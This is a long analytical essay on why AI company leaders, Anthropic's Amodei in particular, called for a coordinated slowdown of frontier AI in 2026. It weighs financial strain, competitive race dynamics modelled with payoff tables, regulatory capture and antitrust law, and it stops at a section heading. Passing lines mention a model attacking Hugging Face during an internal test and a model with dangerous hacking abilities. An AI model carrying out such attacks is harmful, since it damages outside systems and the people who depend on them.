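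A slowdown could still help Anthropic financially by freeing chips for customers. In the first half of 2026, the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, who paid $16.3 billion, or almost $7 for every dollar it cost to serve them. It also told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. If it had moved a tenth of that $5.9 billion in computing power to customers and earned the same return, its revenue would have risen by about $4 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because the customers still waiting may be less willing to pay. This is the most convincing way in which pacing could benefit Anthropic financially, but outsiders can't check whether it happened, because the company doesn't disclose how it decides what share of its chips goes to research.

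### Investment in late 2026

The largest technology companies were still spending heavily in the autumn. In October, Fortune reported that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The Next Web reported the same month that these four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, including some 30-year leases.

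Part of this depends on borrowed money. Reuters reported that the Bank of England warned in late November that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because companies often invest in the same AI developers they sell to. These features make trouble at one company more likely to spread to others.

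The building boom had also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash on operations and long-term assets than they took in. If this kind of strain made leaders want a slower pace, both companies should have supported one. Hassabis, whose company belongs to Alphabet, supported a slower pace, but Zuckerberg opposed it.

Anthropic's finances looked very different. The figures in the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which covers the amended prospectus of 2 November, and from the research company Sacra, which reports the operating loss for the first nine months.

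| 2026 | Revenue | Growth since the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 145% | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

The company also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months, but about $94 billion of it came from accounting changes, mainly because Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Anthropic took in $3.4 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

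Anthropic also had plenty of money in reserve. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

The return to an operating loss in the third quarter doesn't look like a sign that Anthropic was cutting back either. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that a main cause was $5 billion of computing power obtained at short notice, which costs more than computing power under long contracts. Anthropic paid extra for more computing power in the same quarter that Amodei called for a slower pace.

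Anthropic was also signing larger contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the company's long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026, and the amended prospectus put them at about $895 billion. Tom's Hardware calculates that about $245 billion of new minimum payments came after the end of June. Anthropic may have signed some of these contracts before 12 September, and it needs many of the chips for customers, but a company looking for an excuse to spend less would be unlikely to have signed them.

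Those commitments could have made Amodei worry about Anthropic's future finances despite its present wealth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. But slower progress would be a strange response to that worry, because the bills would stay mostly the same and Anthropic would have to increase its revenue to cover them without the new models that had brought in its customers.

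The same check isn't possible for OpenAI because it has filed its prospectus only confidentially. But its 2025 figures were weak and it postponed its listing, so financial strain may explain Altman's agreement better than it explains Amodei's essay.

### Does pacing suit the companies' business?

A company with plenty of money can still profit from restraint. Albergotti argues that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks slower progress would also solve business problems that fast progress has created. For example, Thompson had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could earn high profits because their models worked best inside their own software. He became less sure after Microsoft built software that can switch between OpenAI's, Anthropic's and open-weight models.

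That worry had grown over the summer. *Up the Stack*, a July essay by Narayanan and Kapur, argued that competition would push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it, because the leading models are similar and customers can easily switch. Narayanan and Kapur expected AI companies to earn lasting profits mainly from products built on top of the models, because customers would find those products harder to leave. Slower development of frontier models would give the companies more time to build those products.

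Others say customers don't need better models yet. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, says most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". She thinks AI companies would make more money by selling what they already have. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI for something in 2025, but in almost every business function, fewer than 10% used agents. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025.

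These figures predate the big improvement in agents that began in late 2025, so they may be badly out of date. The National also cites a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, and blames the way companies organise their work. But the trial used tools from early 2025, and inadequate tools are at least as likely an explanation. Mikhailov gives no data for her claim.

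Even if she is right about most customers, they don't bring in most of the revenue. Anthropic has about 40 million small customers, but the 11,900 or so that each spent at least $100,000 in the past year accounted for 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra. PYMNTS itself cites a finding that the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' business revenue. Customers who were with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September, so they don't appear to be struggling to absorb what they already have.

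Anthropic's prospectus provides more direct evidence. According to OnlyCFO, it shows that models released in the six months to the end of September brought in more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue. That is at least $13.6 billion.

Anthropic would not necessarily have lost 80% of its revenue without those models. Many customers presumably moved from an older Claude to a newer one and would have kept paying for the older one if nothing better had existed. Some new versions were also cheaper to use. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Anthropic might have kept much of its income if every company had stopped improving its models in March, but many of those customers could have gone to OpenAI or Google if only Anthropic had stopped.

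Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter suggests the danger of falling behind. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were impressive. When customers can switch easily, a joint slowdown is more attractive to Anthropic and slowing down alone is more dangerous.

AI companies could slow down together without giving up much revenue, at least at first. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*) that a pause would have little effect on growth, because companies could keep serving customers with existing models. This supports the view that the companies could afford to slow down, but it doesn't show that they wanted to for financial reasons.

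Anthropic promoted its speed to investors in its prospectus, the obvious place to impress them with restraint if that was its aim. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, quotes the company's statement there that using Claude internally was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Anthropic did mention that this could create considerable safety risks. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from embedded evaluators, the company treats pacing in the prospectus as something the whole industry must do together. This emphasis on speed counts against both Albergotti's account and the view that Anthropic had put caution first.

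### The share falls of 14 September

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors in New York could first react on Monday 14 September. In early trading, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 1.2% and Nvidia fell 3.6%, according to The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development*. The Los Angeles Times later reported Nvidia at $210.96, down 3%.

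Some of that fall might have happened on any bad day for the market. Economists use an event study to remove this part. They calculate the abnormal return, which in its simplest form is

*AR* = *R* − *β* × *R*ₘ,

where *R* is the share's return that day, *R*ₘ is the market's return, and *β* is how many per cent the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%.

Treat $210.96 as Nvidia's closing price. A 3% fall then means that it had closed at about $217.50 on the Friday before. Assume that the Nasdaq 100 also ended the day down 1.2%, and that Nvidia's *β* is 1.5, which is plausible for a chip maker but not a measured value. The market's fall would then account for a 1.8% fall in Nvidia, and the abnormal return is

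−3% − (1.5 × −1.2%) = −1.2%,

or about $2.60 a share. With a *β* of 1 it would be −1.8%, and with a *β* of 2 only −0.6%.

An abnormal return of −1.2% is small. Suppose the part of Nvidia's daily movement that doesn't come from the market has a standard deviation of 2%. A movement of at least 1.2% in either direction would then happen on more than half of all trading days. But the calculation may remove too much of Nvidia's fall. The Nasdaq 100 contains Nvidia and many other companies that depend on AI, so Amodei's essay may have caused much of the fall in the index too. If the essay caused all of the index's fall, Nvidia's whole 3% fall was abnormal.

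The rest of the chip industry is better evidence, because random movements in individual shares partly cancel out. An index of chip companies fell 5.1% in early trading, which is an abnormal return of −3.3% if we again use 1.5 for *β*. Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make the machines for chip factories, fell 6% each, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 7.4%. These companies earn much of their money when others build new capacity, so they could lose a lot of revenue if building slows.

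Investors therefore seem to have lowered their expectations of chip demand, though not by much in Nvidia's case. A fall of 1.2% would be consistent with investors having come to see a 12% chance of a slowdown that would cut Nvidia's value by 10%, or a 4% chance of one that would cut it by 30%. Deutsche Bank told clients that a lasting fall in AI investment seemed unlikely because companies and countries were still competing hard.

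The falls in share prices are almost no help in working out why Amodei wrote his essay. An investor who expected Anthropic to buy fewer chips would sell Nvidia shares whether Anthropic was frightened, short of money or trying to hold back its rivals. In Fairfield and Charman's terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

SoftBank's fall is slightly more useful evidence. SoftBank owns part of OpenAI, and its shares fell 11% that day. If investors had thought that pacing would make AI companies more profitable, SoftBank's stake should have become more valuable. But Altman had just confirmed that OpenAI would not sell shares that year, which alone would have been bad news for SoftBank. The two announcements came too close together to separate their effects.

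### Which came first

The large falls in AI shares came too late to have caused the calls to slow down in the employees' July statement and Amodei's September essay. Nvidia reached its highest price ever on 6 October, more than three weeks after the essay, so any worry the essay had caused about chip demand had either faded or been outweighed by better news. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the price had fallen 47.5% by 20 November.

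But company leaders may see trouble before the markets do, and there were signs of trouble in the summer. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) mentions reports, published by 8 July, that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. In mid-July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot released cheap, capable models within eight days. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* warned of a price war just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Debt was also a worry before the autumn. On 14 September, The Korea Times described AI companies as increasingly reliant on debt and circular financing while borrowing costs rose around the world.

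The financial explanation therefore passes a hoop test, because there was some financial pressure before the calls. It explains less well who made them. The people who spoke in July were mostly researchers, not investors, lenders or finance chiefs, and they didn't ask for lower spending. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, a newsletter from the week of their statement, predicted that a slowdown would come from hacks by AI models and the resulting rules, not from money.

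Transformer also expected companies to hold models back because they didn't want to be responsible for a catastrophe. That motive is partly financial, since a company whose agents break into a bank could face enormous claims for damages. But that pressure exists only because the technology is dangerous, so it supports the explanation from danger as much as the one from financial strain.

Anthropic's own news was good for most of the summer. Brookhart and his colleagues expected it to make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. On 15 August, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported the company's best results so far. Growth then slowed, and Amodei probably knew this by 12 September, when most of the quarter was over.

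The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, called the warnings "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth", The Korea Times reports. He was right that growth was slowing, at least at Anthropic. But revenue that rises by 47% in three months would more than quadruple in a year at the same rate, so "uncontrollable" is hard to justify. The slowdown could have made Amodei more eager for everyone to slow down, but it can't explain the July statement, which appeared only four weeks into the quarter.

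### Other causes of the autumn sell-off

Nvidia's fall between 6 October and 20 November is a poor measure of how investors felt about AI. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader technology index, fell 17.9% in that time. With a *β* of 1.5, that would account for about a 27% fall in Nvidia, leaving roughly another 21% to explain. The method is less reliable over six weeks than over a day, but Nvidia clearly had problems of its own. Huang left the company in November after a scandal, and Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounting. On 20 November its shares fell 14%, even though it had reported strong results.

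Huang's return on 23 November helps to separate the effects of the leadership crisis from those of doubts about AI. Nvidia's shares and the wider market jumped, so his absence had clearly been part of the trouble. But lenders hardly reacted, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing*. The extra interest that investors demanded to hold companies' bonds instead of US government debt stayed near its highest level since May 2025, and for Oracle and SpaceX it kept rising. Within two days Nvidia's shares had lost almost half of their gains since his return.

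Higher interest rates also lower the value of AI companies, because much of their expected profit lies far in the future. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $68 today at an interest rate of 4%, but about $61 at 5%. Rising rates could therefore have pushed share prices down even if nobody had become more doubtful about AI. Rising rates explain the bond market less well. The extra interest a company pays on its bonds is measured relative to government debt, so a general rise in rates has little effect on it. When that extra interest rises, it usually means lenders think the company has become more likely to default.

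The worries began before the midterm elections. Companies that rent out AI chips had been under pressure over their debts since October, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The Democrats' victory added to the worries by making tougher AI rules and delays to data centres more likely. By 25 November the cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave had reached a record, and CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%.

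Financial strain could still slow AI development. John Belton of the investment firm Gabelli Funds said in late November that investors had begun to expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to peak in 2027 and fall in 2028. If those investors are right, developers will have less new computing power than they had planned for, whether or not they agree to slow down.

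## Testing the explanation from competition

Competition could have led to the September calls in two ways. A company that fears its rivals may build faster than it wants to, and so ask for a rule that slows everyone down. A company in the lead may ask for the same rule to keep its rivals behind. The request fits both motives, but each motive should lead a company to want different details in the rule and to behave differently until it gets one.

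### Why two cautious companies race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and ask why coordination is so difficult.

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100, and a disaster would destroy all of it. If both hold back, they split the market evenly and the chance of disaster is 10%, so each can expect 50 × 0.9 = 45. If only one races, it takes 80 of the 100, but the chance of disaster rises to 30%. If both race, they again split the market evenly, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

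| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 14, B gets 56 |
| **A races** | A gets 56, B gets 14 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Company A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 56 instead of 45 if B doesn't race, and 30 instead of 14 if B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 30, though both would prefer the 45 they would get if neither raced. This result doesn't require either company to be reckless or unaware of the danger, because the payoffs already include it.

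Restraint becomes stable if racing is dangerous enough. Raise the risk to 50% when one company races and 60% when both do. A company that races alone now gets 40, less than the 45 it had, so neither wants to break a truce. But a company that holds back alone gets only 10, compared with 20 if it races too, so a race that has already started would also continue. If *t* is the chance that the rival holds back, a company should hold back only if

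45*t* + 10(1 − *t*) > 40*t* + 20(1 − *t*),

which means that *t* must be more than two thirds. If the risk when both race were 85%, each would get only 7.5 from a race, and holding back would be best whatever the rival did.

Danger and competition could have worked together in 2026. A public appeal for restraint is useless with the first set of payoffs, because a company would race even if it believed its rival would hold back. An appeal can work with the second set, because each company would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. If the summer's incidents raised the leaders' estimates of the risk enough to move them from the first set to the second, they had reason to race in January and to appeal to one another in September.

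A law could have the same effect as fear. With the original payoffs, a penalty of more than 16 for racing would make holding back the better choice for each company, whatever the other company did. Both would then hold back, so each would get 45 instead of 30 and neither would pay the penalty. So even a company that cares only about profit can sincerely ask the government to regulate it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three situations in a more realistic game. Two companies adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the best model is ahead of safety knowledge. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. The companies in the game care only about their own profits. Faster safety research favours pacing,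 but it can't always prevent a race, even if it moves almost as fast as development could. Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This is a good reason to want evaluators inside AI companies.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more gloomily, that if coming second is bad enough, companies may race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In the example, this can happen if one racer is as dangerous as two, with a risk of *q* either way. A company facing a racer then gets 50(1 − *q*) by racing and 20(1 − *q*) by holding back, so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. This is the arithmetic behind the old argument that someone else will build it anyway. Both assume that one company's restraint makes nobody safer.

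### More teams and more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied how the danger changes with the number of competitors and what they know about one another. In their model, each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, in which case every team gets 0. If it succeeds, it gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the teams mind each other's success.

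Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each has less chance of winning to begin with, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

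The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with *e* set to 1 and *µ* set to 2. At these values, differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

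Enmity also matters a great deal. If the five ignorant teams minded losing half as much, the risk would fall from 60% to 20%.

Knowledge adds to the danger here because a team that knows it is weak will take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, the winner is likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

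This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy makes pacing harder, because the two models are about different kinds of information. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, then choose their safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's, companies can respond when they see a rival speed up. Both results favour evaluators who tell competitors whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace but don't reveal how good its models are.

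The result about the number of teams makes motives harder to judge. If fewer teams are safer, someone who cares only about safety may want the same thing as someone who wants a monopoly.

The model leaves out a lot by assuming that teams can't change course, that only the first AI counts, and that safety always slows development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster affects every team equally. In 2026, by contrast, several companies sell similar AI models, and customers can punish a careless company. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Zuckerberg made this argument against a coordinated slowdown, saying that companies have a strong incentive to fix how their models behave because consumers will never buy a dangerous product.

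Amodei also thinks competition can reward safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks racing on both safety and capabilities is a bad deal, especially since a company can set a good example from second place.

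Competition for customers and staff is most effective against faults that those customers and staff can see. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, before any customer could have refused to buy the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace. Favaro and Clark made a similar argument in June, warning that a slowdown in which the least cautious developers caught up "could leave everyone less safe" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

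On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

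The critics are right that a commitment to pause matters most when rivals won't pause, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment because rivals might not. But Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a company in A's position in the first table, which gets 14 if it holds back alone. Whether the decision made the world less safe depends on whether a pause by Anthropic would have slowed anyone else or just moved its customers to OpenAI.

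OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025, according to Rodriguez in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. It updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Armstrong and his colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others. The two companies' policies at least allow this to happen.

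By contrast, Anthropic's delay of pre-training in November did not depend on what rivals did. Within ten months, the company had given up an open-ended promise to pause alone and carried out a short delay alone. A company might do both if it wanted to be careful but wouldn't risk falling far behind.

Competitive pressure therefore explains very well why Amodei asked for everyone to slow down together, but less well why he asked when he did, because the pressure had existed for years.

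### The charge of regulatory capture

The other competitive motive is the wish to hold rivals back. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. According to The New Indian Express, the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they get. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier.

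A company can benefit from regulation without controlling the regulator. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure hurts competitors more. If audits cost every AI developer $50 million a year, they would take about 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 10% for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

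In 1983 Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe how such rules can have both moral supporters and supporters who profit from them. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they faced no legal competition that day.

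Townhall argues that in AI the two groups overlap, because people who invested in Anthropic also fund organizations that campaign for AI regulation. This overlap is a reason to examine those organizations' advice carefully, but it doesn't show whether the investors' fear of AI or their interest in Anthropic's profits came first.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has made the charge most persistently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he said that the standards body proposed by Hassabis would be a "DMV for AI", where models would wait for permission. The day after Amodei's September essay, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, since they were the frontier. Townhall's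 *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post. Sacks added that insisting on their preferred regulations first would show that they were seeking regulatory capture or running "an election-season psyop".

Vice-President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" for AI companies to beg for regulation, and that it came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and control its form, and that this way "they can prevent competition".

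Critics think open-weight developers have the most to lose. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that suppressing open models would force businesses to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. The American Conservative says open models may be the greatest long-term challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI, but notes that Amodei did not mention them. Even a neutral rule could hurt open-weight developers more than others. Anthropic can switch off access to a model if a regulator orders it to. A developer that has published its model's weights can't recall the copies, so it would need to be much surer of approval before releasing a model.

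Chinese developers show little sign of joining a slowdown. ChinaTalk describes two of them, Zhipu and Moonshot, as still "turning the crank". Chinese state media shared the American critics' suspicion. China Daily compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

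### Whom the proposed rules would bind

A company that wanted to burden newcomers would ask for rules that covered them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the legal framework Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These rules would exempt the ten-person start-up that the Washington Examiner worries can't afford compliance staff. They would most burden a company that had just crossed the thresholds and was becoming a serious challenger.

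Townhall raised a better objection in September. Audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb, whereas liability for the harm a product does grows with its sales, and Amodei's essay did not mention liability. He addressed liability in November. Mynavi News reports that he wants to keep existing civil liability, so a company that followed every AI rule would still have to pay for damage caused by its carelessness. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. A company trying to use regulation to protect itself would want the opposite on both points. He may have been answering his critics, but the proposals would still cost Anthropic money.

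The speed limits are harder to judge, because a slowdown that applies equally to everyone helps the leader. Suppose a follower is four months behind and both companies improve by 14 ECI points a year, which makes the gap about 4.7 points. If both slow to 7 points a year, the follower needs eight months instead of four to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can sell a better product for twice as long. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both a sincere company trying to persuade its rivals and a self-interested company trying to protect its lead would say this.

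The waiting period in Amodei's November principles could help or hurt the leading company, depending on how legislators wrote it, so the wording would help show whom the law is for. If only a model that advanced the frontier had to wait 60 days before it could help build its successor, and the leader could do no useful work in that time, a four-month lead would disappear after two generations. If every company's improved models had to wait, the lead would survive.

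### Who else agreed, and who paid

If pacing mainly protected the leaders, companies further behind should have opposed it. Zuckerberg, whose company Townhall considers the most exposed, did oppose Amodei's plan. But Musk and Hassabis endorsed it, although Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, doubts that anyone will catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Their support is only weak evidence against the explanation from advantage, because Musk sells computing power to Anthropic and Google's models are not far behind.

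The employees' statement is further evidence against the explanation from competition. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, write that its signatories came from every American frontier company, although nobody from xAI was on the list in July. Meta's chief AI scientist signed it. Researchers at a company that is behind would gain nothing from a freeze that kept the companies in their current order, unless they expected it to make them safer. But the signatories asked only for the means to slow down.

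Sacks offered his own test when he told the companies to slow down without waiting for new laws. In September, as TechRadar noted, no company had named a model that pacing would delay. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed pre-training, started its 14-day rule and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. By Sacks's standard, this should earn some goodwill, though Anthropic still wants the law.

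The steps did Anthropic little harm with investors. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that its shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. An earlier decision probably hurt the company more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that cared only about its competitive position would probably not have held the model back, although releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities could also have ruined its reputation.

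Export controls fit the explanation from advantage better. Amodei wants America to slow down and to restrict China's access to chips. If both happened, Anthropic could spend more time on each model while its cheapest foreign competitors struggled to catch up. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute gives a reason to doubt that the restrictions would lead to a wider slowdown. In one of the preprint's four scenarios, The New Indian Express explains, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Yet by the newspaper's count, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

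Still, Amodei had supported chip controls in January, when he thought a substantial slowdown was impossible, so he did not come up with them to make pacing profitable. Someone who sincerely feared both a fast race and a Chinese lead would want them too. The controls show that his plan suits Anthropic, but they barely help us tell whether he is motivated by competition or by those fears.

A wish to hold rivals back explains the timing fairly well, since by September cheap models were threatening Anthropic's lead. It explains the content of the proposals less well. Amodei asked for liability, stricter state laws and thresholds that exempt small companies, and a company seeking only an advantage would have included these only to look sincere.

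### Agreements on pace and antitrust law

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they needed an exemption from antitrust law. He was right that either company could slow down alone without one. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that American courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification, and agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement of this kind. Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits of a pause, it might not count safety among them. An engineers' association once defended its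 ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. A company that decides for itself to pause is fairly safe because it has made no agreement. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output. A formal pact carries the most risk. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

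Specialists disagree about how a court would rule. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks the companies chose their words badly. In his view, if they had talked about developing safety procedures together, slower releases would have been a side effect instead of the purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and so helps competition. Common standards also carry legal risk. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies would be wise to agree only on a minimum level of safety, so that each remains free to exceed it.

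Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) writes that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, but don't want the companies to arrange it privately.

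Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement between the companies, and their later conduct doesn't add much. OpenAI paused in August and September after its own incidents, and Anthropic delayed a different kind of training in November, which suggests that they had not agreed on what to restrict or when.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. But Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance on lawful safety cooperation when *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* was published in 2025, so the concern predates September 2026. Guidance is also a smaller request than an exemption and would give a cartel less cover. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing law, such as the statute that covers joint research.

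Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and Congress would set the pace instead of the competitors. He thought this was the least likely outcome in the near term, but he was writing in June, before the attack on Hugging Face and the midterm elections.

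## The part played by governments and voters

One possible explanation is that the companies called for a slower pace in September because they expected voters and politicians to force one on them. If a law is coming anyway, an AI company may do better to ask for one than to fight it, because it looks responsible and has more say in what the law requires. This explanation could be true only if the threat was visible by 12 September and serious enough to worry companies with billions of dollars at stake.

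### What the public wanted

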